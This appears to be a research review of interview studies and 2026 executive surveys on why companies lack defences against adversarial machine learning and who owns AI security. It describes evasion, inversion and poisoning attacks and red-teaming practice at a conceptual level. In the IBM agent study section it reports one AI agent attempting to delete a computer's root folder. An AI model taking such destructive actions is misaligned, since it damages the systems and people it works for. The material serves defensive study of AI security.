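Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, investigated why companies had not put defences in place. They interviewed 21 data scientists, data engineers and people in similar jobs, labelled P01 to P21, including a pilot interviewee they already knew. They recruited through Upwork, a freelancing website, offering the interview as a job paying $89 for 90 minutes. Applicants needed at least a year's experience developing predictive models, or gathering data for them, in a company.

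The advertisement did not mention security or privacy, so the study probably attracted fewer people with a special interest in the subject than the surveys did. The interviews, which averaged 80 minutes, also left security until late. Participants first talked about how they learned new things, then about their team and project, then about general security. The interviewers then asked whether they had heard of AML, had them explain it, and gave them a definition. The explanations showed that a few people who said they knew of AML had confused it with generative adversarial networks, a technique in which two models train against each other to produce realistic images or other data.

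Nearly half of the participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning (AML), and only one had ever implemented a defence against it. One participant reported having a dedicated AML team at their organisation. One had tested a model for vulnerability to these attacks before release, but nobody monitored a running model for them.

Mink and colleagues stress that they were looking for obstacles, not measuring how common each one was. They stopped recruiting when interviews no longer produced new themes, which suggests they had heard most of what similar participants would say, but people in different positions might have named other obstacles.

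The participants were recruited through a freelancing site, but only three of the 21 described themselves as freelancers, contractors or self-employed. Twelve were full-time employees, one worked part-time, three were students and two were looking for work. Freelancers may know little about how a company divides its work, but the participants' youth is a bigger concern. Their average age was 27, and 15 had no more than four years' experience. A junior data scientist might not know that a manager two levels up had taken responsibility for model security.

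Upwork members do not seem unusually ignorant of security in general. In *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies*, Kaur, Amft and colleagues (2022) surveyed 706 people from six sources that researchers use to find software developers. Upwork was among the four sources whose members reported the most professional experience, and its members often reported a good deal of experience with security tasks. However, these were self-reports from software developers, who may have more experience with security than data scientists do.

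The interviewees also had less academic backgrounds than participants in earlier studies. Eleven had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, whereas most of Boenisch and colleagues' survey respondents had at least a master's. The interviewees worked in 14 countries, in fields from postal logistics to online shopping. The sample does not represent the profession, but it includes practitioners whom researchers miss when they recruit through universities and specialist groups.

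### Why AML did not reach practitioners

Several participants said there was more new knowledge in ML than anyone could absorb. P10 thought people sometimes came across things by chance. People therefore tended to learn what a project, an employer or a degree required. Mink and colleagues examined these requirements, and the materials people used to meet them, to see why AML was missing.

**Project requirements.** Participants learned something new mainly because a new task required it, and clients or managers usually set those tasks. Participants doubted that these people knew or cared about AML. Only P07, who worked on military data, remembered a task that explicitly included it. Even there, clients often did not ask for it, and P07's team had to convince data suppliers that the attacks were real. A team can add AML to the requirements itself only if it already knows about AML; otherwise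 it waits for a client to ask.

Companies' compliance training taught people to choose safe passwords, control access to code and data, and recognise phishing. It was the only security training several participants had ever received, and it did not cover attacks on models. A few had taken more specialised courses, often because clients or regulators expected it. P15 had obtained certificates to persuade big clients that the company took data privacy seriously.

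Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in AML that could give clients the same reassurance. In February 2026, however, CompTIA, an organisation that certifies IT staff, launched SecAI+, a certificate in securing AI systems and using AI in security work, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *CompTIA launches SecAI+ to tackle AI security skills* (2026). CompTIA's announcement, *Where AI and cybersecurity converge*, describes it as an addition to existing cybersecurity certificates, so it is more likely to teach security staff about models than to teach data scientists about security.

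Three participants had come across AML at university, all on master's programmes. Two described courses that consisted largely of reading research papers. The third had heard two or three lectures about data privacy as part of a data science course. All three could name at least one threat to real systems, but none could describe a defence concretely.

In Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, people with AML training were more concerned but did not clearly take more protective measures. This may be because some courses taught attacks without defences. But three interviewees are too few to show that most courses are like this, and the many other interviewees with degrees had not encountered the subject at all.

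Online courses on sites such as Coursera and Udemy were an important source of ML knowledge for the interviewees, particularly those with degrees in other fields. None of them had learned about adversarial machine learning there, and Mink and colleagues knew of no course on it on either site. Coursera now offers one, Packt's *CompTIA SecAI+ (CY0-001) Certification Exam Prep Specialization*, which takes about 40 hours and teaches students to assess the weaknesses of AI systems. But a data scientist whose employer does not require it still has little reason to choose it over a course on a new modelling technique.

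Most of the knowledge about AML was in research papers, but participants had trouble using them. P20 had no time to read as much as a specialist. P07 estimated that one practitioner in ten could understand academic papers. P02 had to read some papers three or four times because they skipped the basics, and P03 rarely found any discussion of whether a technique was practical. P16 said that reproducing published results was never straightforward, so even someone who understood a paper might not be able to apply it.

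Several participants had heard of adversarial machine learning (AML) only through blog posts on Medium, Twitter, Reddit or a podcast, usually by chance. P03 remembered podcasts about fooling image detection and posting fake reviews, but had not connected them with their own work. The coverage dealt more with attacks than with defences. For other ML topics, participants often started with a blog post and then studied the subject in depth, but nobody reported doing this with AML. Mink and colleagues suggest that AML seemed irrelevant to participants' jobs or that the posts did not point them to anything more useful.

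Participants relied on colleagues to recommend courses and papers and to explain the difficult parts. Only P07 had colleagues who specialised in ML security. Companies also ran hackathons and lunchtime talks, partly so that people would hear about work outside their own projects. P13's company wanted its talks to cover a wide range of subjects, but P13 said none had been about security. P03 thought that most data scientists got their new information from conferences, because the company paid for them. No participant could recall a company event that featured adversarial machine learning or anyone from the security team.

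Participants also used books, online forums and other people's code to learn ML, but not to learn AML. They did not say why. The material may have been unavailable, or they may never have looked for it.

The interviews suggest that practice and self-study, the most common sources of knowledge in Boenisch and colleagues' survey, have limits. People learn AML through practice only if their projects include it, and they can't study it on their own if they don't know it exists. Hearing about AML during the interview made some participants, such as P14, want to look for courses. Others were unmoved, including P13, who considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Better courses would help people like P14 more than people like P13, who would probably need an employer to insist that they learn about AML.

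### Two mistaken ideas of how an attack works

Some participants who had heard of AML misunderstood it in ways that could leave their own systems open to attack. P15 worked for a data science contractor that offered its models through an API. When asked about evasion, P15 said it could happen only if someone got deep into the company's internal systems and changed the data there, so P15 was not very worried.

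Anyone who can query a model can attack it without breaking into the company's systems, by repeatedly changing an input slightly and checking the answer until the model makes the desired mistake. Researchers had shown years earlier that this works even if the attacker doesn't know the model's internal design. P15's team occasionally compared its current data with the previous month's, which might have revealed large-scale tampering, but a single altered input would hardly affect the statistics. Because P15 imagined the attack happening behind the company's defences, there seemed to be no need to test the model with hostile inputs or watch for suspicious queries.

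P08 was a data scientist and manager in banking. The organisation used sensitive financial data to train models that predicted things such as property prices and credit scores. Clients could submit their own inputs and receive the results. P08 worried most about data breaches and believed that the security team would stop any attack before it reached the models.

That would be true of someone breaking in, but a dishonest client with a valid login could attempt inversion or membership inference through queries that look like normal use. Mink and colleagues point out that preventing this requires ML-specific defences, such as differential privacy. The data scientists would have to build that into the model's training, but P08 expected the security team to deal with the problem.

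P08, a manager, illustrates several of the study's findings. P08 had learned about AML from podcasts that covered hackers more than models, described the security team as "relatively isolated", and had never worked on a project with it. Neither side had therefore had much chance to find out that each might be relying on the other.

Mink and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from what P15 and P08 told them and did not attack either system, so it is uncertain how much an attacker could have achieved. The bank's models, for example, might have revealed very little about individuals. The two cases do show that both people left the risk out because they misunderstood what an attacker needed, not because they had considered it and decided to accept it.

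Several participants formed these misunderstandings when the interviewers defined AML and gave examples, and only a detailed discussion cleared them up. Similarly, a written description of a "backdoor" by Bieringer and colleagues led a participant to think of malicious software libraries. A paragraph about AML in a company's annual security training could therefore make people more confident without making them better informed.

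### Why nobody had the job

Defending against poisoning requires information from several teams, but participants often knew little about what other teams did. P14 was usually not involved in gathering data. P02 did not know whether the data engineers took any security measures, and P13, a data engineer, did not know much about what others would build with the data. Several people still considered their data safe because it came from inside the company or from a client. "We just get it from [the client] and then we train," P02 said. The data scientist at the invented bank who trusted the broker's file made the same assumption.

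The security team was often even more distant. P08 said the machine-learning and security teams lived in "two different sets of worlds". Some participants dealt with security staff who inspected their systems, but these inspections covered servers, data transfers and other infrastructure, not how the model responded to hostile inputs.

When the interviewers asked who was responsible for security, P02 replied that there was no such person. P09, asked about protecting models from hackers, said that nobody cared about it in the companies they worked in. It is hard to know how literally to take these answers, because Mink and colleagues did not interview the participants' managers or security colleagues. Someone may have been responsible without the data scientists knowing. The effect on the model could be much the same, since P02 would not have known whom to ask for help, but the company would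 only have to tell its staff who was responsible instead of appointing someone.

When responsibility was not clearly assigned, participants relied on their own ideas about their duties. Some felt personally obliged to protect people's data. P20 had removed private information from a dataset without being asked, P03 said they would "personally care", and P06 spoke of "a code of honor". Others did only what their role required. P14 followed the company's rules, and P11 followed the protocols.

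A sense of duty helps only with dangers that a person knows about. The risk of leaking private data is widely known, so a conscientious data scientist may delete some private data. But nearly half of the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning (AML), so a sense of duty would not have led them to test a model for evasion.

Several participants wanted someone else to handle AML after learning what it was. P17 said, "It's not my problem, actually", and assigned it to the security programmer. P01 suggested that web developers step in if an attack caused a bug, P11 named the security or IT staff, and P20 said the company's owner would be responsible for a breach. None of them seems to have considered whether the person they named knew anything about ML.

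P20 removed private data without being asked, but would also hold the owner responsible. These positions are consistent if P20 felt responsible for working carefully but thought the owner was accountable for the result. P17 and P11, by contrast, were handing the work itself to someone else, so the statements do not all show the same degree of indifference.

The three studies interviewed very different groups: staff of mostly large, security-conscious organisations, managers and specialists at small European firms, and young practitioners around the world. In all three, some interviewees expected others to deal with attacks on models, whether software providers, clients, other teams or the owner, so this tendency is probably not specific to one sample. But the studies are not fully independent. Bieringer and colleagues partly used Kumar and colleagues' results to choose which attacks to present,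 and Mink and colleagues adapted their definition of adversarial machine learning from Bieringer and colleagues.

### Deadlines, money and accuracy

Even people who wanted defences saw obstacles to getting them. P17 said project deadlines were so short that there was "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". P20 would have needed extra time just to understand the subject. P07, who knew the most about it, estimated that a proper defence would take three or four highly paid experts and cost millions of dollars a year, which a defence agency might pay but a small company could not.

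Participants disagreed about whether to give up accuracy for security. P17 thought that customers would accept a less accurate model if an attack could make the whole project collapse. P11 described a bank that would not, because every loss of accuracy cost it money, and said that the security staff should adapt rather than the people who built the models. Neither a data scientist nor a security analyst has the authority to settle such a conflict, so the model stays as it is unless someone more senior makes the decision.

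Ready-made defences would reduce some of these costs. Participants said they would look for a Python package or a function in Google's cloud service, but none knew of an existing tool for AML. Several existed, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose users Grosse and colleagues had recruited for their 2022 survey. Kumar and colleagues' security analysts had believed that the popular ML libraries already protected them. Mink and colleagues' participants did not believe this, but several wished the libraries offered that protection.

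Companies may also lack defences because they do not need them much. A position paper for the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning argues that real attackers use simple tactics against ML systems, and that security practitioners have therefore not made AML defences a priority. One of Bieringer and colleagues' participants, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen criminals commit partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems or in the processes around them, probably without knowing that AML existed. The analyst who told Kumar and colleagues that phishing and malware came first may have had the right priorities.

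This argument is a good reason not to spend millions on defences against sophisticated attacks, but it does not justify having nobody responsible for the question, since someone has to notice even a simple attack on a model. P15 and P08 also never made the choice it describes. Other practitioners dismissed a threat because they had not seen it happen. One participant in Bieringer and colleagues' study, whose company let the public upload images, was not concerned about poisoning for this reason. But none of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, so most of them would have had no way of knowing if one had happened.

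## Interviews with privacy staff, red teams and developers of AI agents

Five interview studies published between 2024 and 2026 include companies that build on language models, which the earlier interviews barely covered. The five studies are about privacy, red teaming (deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its flaws) and AI agents. None included a direct question about who protects a model against attack, but each has findings on who does a closely related job or how people learn it.

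Four of the five studies recruited people who already dealt with these risks, whereas Mink and colleagues had advertised their interviews without mentioning security. So the newer interviewees would probably have known more about the risks even if the profession had not changed.

### Who does privacy work on AI products

Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, interviewed 35 practitioners at 25 companies, five of them start-ups, about how they handled privacy in consumer products that used AI. The most common roles were researcher, software engineer and designer, so the study mainly reflects product teams' views of privacy work. Fourteen participants worked on recommender systems and ten on chatbots. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, alumni networks and social media, and accepted only people who had taken part in discussions about users'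 privacy. They do not say when the interviews took place.

Product teams shared privacy work with specialists. Eleven participants consulted their company's privacy or legal experts, and some needed their products to pass a separate privacy team's review. Five said they did not consider privacy at all in their own work because another team was responsible for it. "There's a legal team totally... for that purpose," a software engineer explained. By contrast, some of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had no team to ask about model security.

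Participants did privacy work mainly because the law required it. Nineteen mentioned compliance with rules such as the GDPR, nine mentioned clients or competition, and five mentioned a personal wish to build AI responsibly. "We don't do it by choice, like it's always enforced," said a machine-learning engineer. But compliance also gave people a reason to do no more than the rules required. When a lead designer raised users' concerns that went beyond the rules, colleagues replied that the product already met the requirements. A technical lead said that people who did privacy properly finished less work and got promoted more slowly. Nineteen participants also described extra engineering work, such as building more complicated systems for handling data.

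Participants got their guidance from these sources:

| Source of guidance | Practitioners (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Mandatory company training | 18 |
| Privacy and legal experts in the company | 11 |
| Internal design documents, including other teams' solutions | 9 |
| Software tools that flag risky code or ask about user data | 3 |
| Checklists and review forms | 3 |

Training was the most common source of guidance but one of the least useful. A software engineer said it offered "nothing but a general concept", and participants generally found that it did not help with AI products. They could get more specific answers from experts and design documents, but only if they knew what to ask. Nine participants had to judge for themselves how privacy requirements applied to their product. The remark in the paper's title came from the lead designer, who had no standard for comparison because they could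 not see how other companies handled the same problems.

Fourteen participants worried about leaks and unauthorised access, and ten about data that could identify someone. Nobody discussed attacks that recover personal data from a trained model. Lee and colleagues deliberately gave no examples of AI-specific threats, so this does not prove that participants were unaware of such attacks. The researchers suggest that participants either did not know of them or worked with procedures that did not cover them. At the invented bank, the legal staff might check whether the bank may use the broker's records, and the security team might check who can open the file, without anyone asking what a partner could learn about those records by querying the finished model.

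### What developers know when someone names the risk

Interviewers got a different response when they named such attacks. For *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 developers between June and August 2024. All but one were based in Europe, and their work ranged from AI research to adding AI features to company software. After an open discussion of privacy risks in general-purpose AI, such as language models and image generators, the researchers asked participants to rank five groups of risks by urgency.

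Participants ranked the groups of risks in 23 different orders. Misuse of AI for harmful purposes, poor management of data, and models that memorise and leak their training data each got seven first places. Only one person put adversarial inference and inversion first, and that group had the lowest average rank. Some participants thought such attacks were rare and needed considerable skill, and one had found that they were not a big issue in more controlled settings. These participants were giving a known risk a low priority, whereas Mink and colleagues' interviews revealed a mistaken belief that an attacker would have to break in. However, Klymenko and colleagues suspect that some participants considered the attacks less urgent because they were unclear about what the attacks involved.

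The researchers also presented 19 protective techniques and found that participants were generally familiar with them. They conclude that awareness has increased since Boenisch and colleagues' 2020 survey, but the two samples are too different to establish this. Fourteen of the 25 developers had worked with AI for at least ten years, far longer than most of the 2020 respondents. In the 2020 survey, more experienced respondents were also more aware. The 2024 participants also received the full interview guide beforehand, so they could look up anything unfamiliar.

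Participants often cleaned or anonymised data. They were also familiar with more advanced techniques such as differential privacy, but few could point to a real product that used one. One developer thought that adopting the technical solutions was "just a matter of effort". Others objected that some techniques were slow or expensive, made results less useful or could not protect people fully. People who know of a technique may therefore have a good reason not to use it, so a course that only introduced more techniques would not help much.

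When the researchers asked who was ultimately responsible for protecting privacy in AI, nine of the 25 participants named governments and regulators, eight named AI providers, four named users, and four named universities and other educators. A company that builds a product on another company's model does not clearly belong to any of these groups, although 11 participants worked on integrating AI features. The question was about AI in general, so an engineer could name regulators and still have privacy tasks at work. Google partly funded the study and employed three of its authors, and as a supplier of models it has an interest in how people divide responsibility between providers and users.

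### Where red teams sit and who acts on their findings

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harm to users or did closely related work. Five were red teamers inside technology companies, two worked for outside testing firms, and three were engineers who did red teaming alongside their main jobs. The others were a product manager, an outside expert on crisis management and five university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience. Much of their testing concerned offensive, false or politically restricted output, so the study only partly covers machine-learning security.

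Red teams were usually smaller than the blue teams, the engineers who defend the system and repair its faults. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The work could also be distressing, because some testers spent their days looking at violent or pornographic output. Managers at one company gradually assigned the pornography testing to women, who they thought were less likely to quit.

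Red teams are supposed to report flaws for the developers or the blue team to fix, but some red teamers also recommended or worked out the fix themselves. Whether anyone carried it out depended on people with more authority. A contractor's team testing weather-prediction software found a way to interrupt its core functions. The leadership ordered the team to stop, and the defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design.

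Ren and colleagues use the term organisational resistance for an organisation's refusal to fix a serious flaw that its red team has found. Late testing makes resistance more likely. Eleven participants said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four placed it just before public release. A major repair at that stage means redoing finished work and might delay the release. On the fifth day of one test, a contractor's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to save trouble later.

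Organisational inertia means that a red team finds few or no risks in a system that may be unsafe, because the team's circumstances discourage a proper search. One researcher said that red teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults where those colleagues already expected them. In another case, a manager assumed that the engineers must have fixed any fault already documented online and told testers to ignore those faults, so the test would not have revealed any that remained.

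Inertia and resistance need different remedies. A better-trained red team might overcome inertia, and Ren and colleagues suggest bringing in outsiders who do not share the developers' assumptions. Better training would do little to reduce resistance, because the testers have already found the flaw. Testing earlier would make repairs easier, but someone would still need the authority to delay a release.

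The researchers also describe "organizational mediocracy", in which a company fixes only its worst problems to avoid attention from regulators. A red teamer at an e-commerce company said the company would not be the least compliant in AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". Official requirements could also narrow the testing. The crisis-management expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to check whether a government chatbot would reproduce any of them, which could show only whether the chatbot avoided those terms in the test.

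The accounts of resistance come almost entirely from testers. Ren and colleagues interviewed one product manager but no executives who had rejected a finding, and some of those executives may have had reasons the testers did not know about. The five university researchers could say more about how people develop tests than about how companies respond to them. Chinese rules on political content also give red teams in China a task that many teams elsewhere do not have.

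### How red teamers learn

Ren and colleagues describe interview questions about daily work, tools, colleagues and stress, but not training, which participants mentioned only in passing. For example, one testing firm recruited particularly aggressive users and trained them to join its professional testers. Many participants were new to the work, so they probably learned much of it on the job.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence of what people bring to the work. The researchers interviewed 22 people who had created or reused public datasets for red teaming language models. These datasets contain prompts or conversations meant to provoke harmful answers, and developers use them to test whether a model refuses. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part,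 so the study cannot show where companies place their red teams or who acts on their findings.

All the participants had a background in computer science, and their specialism influenced how they understood red teaming. Twenty treated it as a search for as many different failures as possible. The other two, both from natural language processing, treated it as recognising unacceptable text, which their field had studied for years. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although some saw the need to. A postdoctoral researcher pointed out that only a professional in the relevant field could judge whether some dangerous-looking answers were accurate enough to be harmful.

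Ten participants reused existing datasets and, in most cases, adopted someone else's definition of harm as a result. Some made changes. One removed 100 prompts about copyright because the labels did not match his understanding of the law, and another concentrated on illegal activity because it seemed more serious than false news about celebrities. These may be sensible choices for a research paper, but a bank that tested its customer assistant with such a dataset would learn little about whether the assistant revealed account details. One research scientist instead first asked what the application was for, then chose test data to suit it. The bank would have to do the same, but a data scientist who knew red teaming only from published benchmarks might not realise this.

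### Risks that developers of AI agents notice

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that can plan several steps and carry them out with other software, for example by searching a database and then changing a record. Its mistakes can therefore do damage without a person first reading and acting on an answer. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers who had built such agents at IBM, each from a different product team. The agents' uses included customer support, IT problems and internal company services.

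Before the interview, participants chose three principles, such as privacy or reliability, that concerned them most for their product. The interviewer then asked about recent discussions of related risks. The developers raised these risks most often:

| Risk | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results, which can build up over several steps | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
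| Leaks of personal data or company secrets | 14 |
| Misuse of, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |
| Breaches of the rules set for the agent | 8 |
| Behaviour that developers cannot reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear accountability for an agent's actions | 8 |

Three developers also worried that an outsider might take control of an agent. One developer, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted protection against prompt injection at every step. In another case, the cybersecurity team noticed an agent trying to delete the root folder, which contains all of a computer's files. That team was monitoring what the system did, unlike the security staff described in Mink and colleagues' interviews.

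Each developer then ranked five risks that the researchers had drawn at random from those the developer considered relevant. Because the developers ranked different risks, the exercise could not produce an overall order, but their explanations show why they ranked some risks higher than others. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent do its task badly, 13 prioritized those that would put users off, and 12 prioritized failures that would be serious once the product was running. Eleven mentioned legal compliance, and nine mentioned the company's or clients' priorities.

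Developers gave security high priority when a breach would also hurt the product. One prioritized preventing leaks of personal data because clients always asked about them. Another postponed addressing the risk that people might trust the agent too much, which belonged "much longer along the road map". A developer also ranked leaks of company data highly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. This was a more cautious response to uncertainty than dismissing attacks because they had never seen one, as other practitioners had.

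### Which risks developers consider theirs

The developers accepted responsibility for much of what they could change in their own software. Fourteen had added checks that an agent had done its task correctly, 11 filtered the data going in or out, and nine restricted the data or tools the agent could use. Others limited the agent to a fixed sequence of steps. These developers had done far more than Mink and colleagues' interviewees, but Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of agents, and most of these measures also guard against ordinary errors.

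Fifteen of the 35 said that some risks lay outside their control or their job. One developer, who said "I'm the tech guy", would make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible but considered any remaining problem the organisation's responsibility. Another developer's agent depended on a different team's tool, which had a vulnerability. Fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the developer's team had to work around it. A third developer worked on a system that combined agents from several teams, which made it hard to say who was responsible when an action failed.

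In all three cases, the responsibility went to another part of IBM, not to a model supplier. Lee and colleagues do not count how many developers left risks to the supplier, but they describe some reliance on it. One developer worried less about a certain kind of error because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". Fourteen developers judged a risk's urgency partly by their confidence in the model, tools and design they were using. Nine tested and selected models or improved the data that their agents used. They seem to have treated the model mostly as a component to choose well, since a product team can replace a bad model more easily than repair it. Even if a law or contract gives the supplier duties, the product team still has to find out whether the model behaves safely with the team's own tools and data.

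Developers disagreed about whether users are to blame for an agent's mistakes. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if it failed. Another wanted to separate the agent's mistakes from the employee's, because "you don't want to fire an employee because of it".

Some safeguards shift part of the job to users, whether or not anyone intends it. Seven developers had users approve or correct an agent's plans or actions, for example before it deleted something. This can prevent a disaster, but only if the user understands what the agent is about to do. Sixteen developers considered it a risk that agents may take actions nobody can explain or trace, so a user may sometimes approve a step without enough information to judge it. Another developer warned users that the agent might be wrong, but called this "a crappy solution."

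IBM had an AI ethics board and company-wide software for AI governance, yet nine developers said they had little established guidance on the risks of agents. One spoke of "zero resources available", and another could not find senior colleagues with experience of building agents. Twenty-two developers said that safeguards took extra engineering work, and seventeen worried that the safeguards were unreliable, often because one language model was checking another. The researchers did not assess how well IBM's governance covered agents, and these problems may have had more to do with the technology being new than with IBM.

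All the interviewees worked at IBM, and so did three of the people who analysed the interviews. Those three discussed the analysis with colleagues from outside the company to reduce bias. Developers at a start-up with no cybersecurity team or ethics board might have had to handle more of the risks themselves, or might have missed some.

### Whether practitioners lack knowledge or support

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Responsible AI includes fairness, transparency, privacy, security and safety. The review distinguishes awareness, which is recognising that these issues are important to the organisation, from knowledge, which is having the skills to deal with them.

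According to the review, practitioners have become more aware of AI ethics. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who did not consider fairness or transparency relevant to their work, while later ones found that people in many roles did. Most of this evidence compares different groups of people. A study by Vaast is more convincing because it returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners it had covered in 2020, and they reported that AI ethics had become a more important issue. Companies have also made some of the work routine by appointing specialists, writing internal policies and setting up procedures for testing fairness, explaining models' decisions and documenting systems.

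More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 reported that they lacked organisational support. Some misread the results of tools they did not understand, which could make them overconfident in a model. Specialist teams were short of staff and often had to meet product teams' deadlines. Generative AI seems to have worsened the lack of expertise, partly because it is harder to define a correct or fair answer when a model can produce almost any text. Deng and colleagues recommend mentoring and training at work as well as university courses, because people learn much of this job while doing it.

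The counts show how often researchers encountered a problem, not how severe it was or how many companies had it. Interviews were the main method. Only two papers reported controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. The review also covers *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, so it does not independently confirm that study's findings about privacy.

For responsible AI in general, the review supports the view that practitioners have gone from not knowing their duties to recognising them but lacking the time, skill or staff to carry them out. Privacy fits this description fairly well. The law made it somebody's job and companies offered training, but practitioners still had to work out for themselves how the rules applied to AI. It is less clear that the same change has happened in ML security, because the review's three examples of growing professionalism are fairness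 testing, explanation and documentation, none of which defends against attackers.

Most of the newer interviews included only people who already dealt with such risks, so they do not establish how aware practitioners are in general. Specialists could be short of support while many ordinary practitioners are still unaware of the attacks.

Calling a duty under-resourced also assumes that somebody has it. More time and training would help a developer whose job includes testing an agent against attack. They would have helped less for the IBM developer whose agent relied on another team's vulnerable tool, because that developer already knew about the flaw but lacked the authority to get it fixed.

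## Surveys of security chiefs and executives

Getting another team to repair a vulnerable tool usually takes an executive's authority. Respondents to several surveys in 2026 reported which executive has that authority over AI, and their answers show who is formally accountable. Nearly all of these surveys come from companies that sell security products, advice or recruitment. Most also group together staff use of chatbots, software bought from a supplier and models the company trains itself, so an answer may concern any of them.

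### The head of AI security

The most detailed figures come from a benchmark by IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, which recruits executives. Hinton (2026) reports in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* that 514 CISOs answered the benchmark's questions about AI. The table groups them by their company's annual revenue. The chief information officer (CIO) runs IT.

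| | Under $1 billion (249 CISOs) | $1 billion to $10 billion (192) | $10 billion or more (73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated head of AI security | 6% | 9% (probably) | 18% |
| Head of AI security who also has another leadership job | 38% | — | 47% |
| CISO primarily accountable for AI governance | 26% | 11% | 7% |
| CIO primarily accountable for AI governance | 20% | 38% | 18% |
| Board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI fully in place | 9% | 9% | 21% |

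Sixty-five per cent of the largest companies have a head of AI security, but in most cases that person also has other duties. Infosecurity Magazine compares this figure with 9% for medium-sized companies and 6% for smaller ones. The roughly tenfold gap between the largest and smaller companies is exaggerated, because the 65% includes combined positions and the 6% includes only dedicated ones. When combined positions are included, 44% of the smaller companies have a head of AI security. The 9% probably also includes only dedicated positions, since otherwise medium-sized companies would have the role far less often than both smaller and larger ones.

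The figures for the largest companies are also imprecise because they come from only 73 companies. Sixty-five per cent of these is about 47 companies, and a random sample of 73 would have a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way. Only about 13 of the 73 had someone whose whole job was AI security.

IANS calls the role one of the fastest-emerging in its data, but it first asked these questions in 2026, so it could not measure growth. Its research director told Hinton that respondents mentioned this new role more often than any other, and that some of those mentions were write-in answers. Artico Search recruits security executives, so it would benefit if more companies wanted to hire them.

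The title also gives little information about the work. Hinton describes the head of AI security as a security leader responsible for AI risk, which could mean testing the bank's credit-scoring model or deciding which chatbots the staff may use. Someone who also runs another part of the security team might have little time for either.

Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) suggests that companies have gone much further. In its survey of 650 CISOs, 78% said they had created dedicated security teams for AI agents. Splunk sells software for monitoring computer systems, and a "dedicated team" could be a few existing engineers with a new assignment. The 78% and IANS's 18% can both be accurate, because a company can set up a team without giving anyone the title of head, and a team that looks after agents need not protect a model that scores loans.

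### Who is accountable for AI governance

The larger the company, the less likely its CISO is to be accountable for AI governance. The CISO's share falls from 26% at the smallest companies to 7% at the largest, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The accountable executive is most often the CISO at the smallest companies and the CIO at medium-sized ones. At the largest, it is most often a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22%, but that is about 16 companies, compared with about 13 where the CIO is accountable. Large companies can probably afford a separate executive for AI, while small ones have to give the job to someone they already employ.

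Between 14% and 19% of CISOs in each size group said that no single executive was accountable (Hinton gives the lower figure as 15%). Between 43% and 48% of companies in each group had no plans for a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

Three other surveys asked about accountability in 2026. For its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries between May and July. It asked chief executives and security and risk leaders who was accountable for AI governance and risk management. Twenty-nine per cent named the CIO, the chief technology officer (CTO) or the technology function, 26% named a dedicated AI leader or function, and 17% named the CISO or the cybersecurity function. PwC presents these answers as descriptions of current arrangements, whereas Klymenko and colleagues' question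 about who was ultimately responsible for privacy invited an opinion.

ISACA, a professional body that certifies IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 IT and security professionals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* reports that 28% said board-level executives were responsible for managing AI applications, 18% named the CIO or CTO, and 13% named the CISO. A fifth did not know who was accountable.

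Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, and Sounil Yu have also published the results of the short survey announced on the SANS Institute's course page. More than 300 security professionals completed it. The most common answer, given by fewer than half, was that the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions. One in eight said that several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation had not yet established accountability. More than a quarter must therefore have given some other answer, such as a different executive.

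### Why the figures differ

The CISO's share ranges from 7% to nearly half, depending on the survey.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | CISO accountable | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search, in Hinton | CISOs | AI governance | 7% to 26%, by company size | 14% to 19% |
| PwC | Chief executives, security and risk leaders | AI governance and risk management | 17% | — |
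| ISACA, in Infosecurity Magazine | IT and security professionals | AI applications | 13% | 20% did not know |
| Zeltser and Yu | Security professionals | AI security decisions | Under half | About 25% |

Company size accounts for most of the apparent gap between IANS and PwC. PwC gives one figure for companies of all sizes, so the fair comparison is with an average of IANS's three groups, weighted by the number of CISOs in each:

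(249 × 26% + 192 × 11% + 73 × 7%) / 514 = about 18%

This is almost the same as PwC's 17%. The same calculation gives about 26% for the CIO, close to PwC's 29% for the CIO, CTO and technology function together. The two surveys do not contradict each other, but the match is partly luck because PwC's sample has a different mix of companies, with more than a third of respondents at companies with revenue of at least $5 billion.

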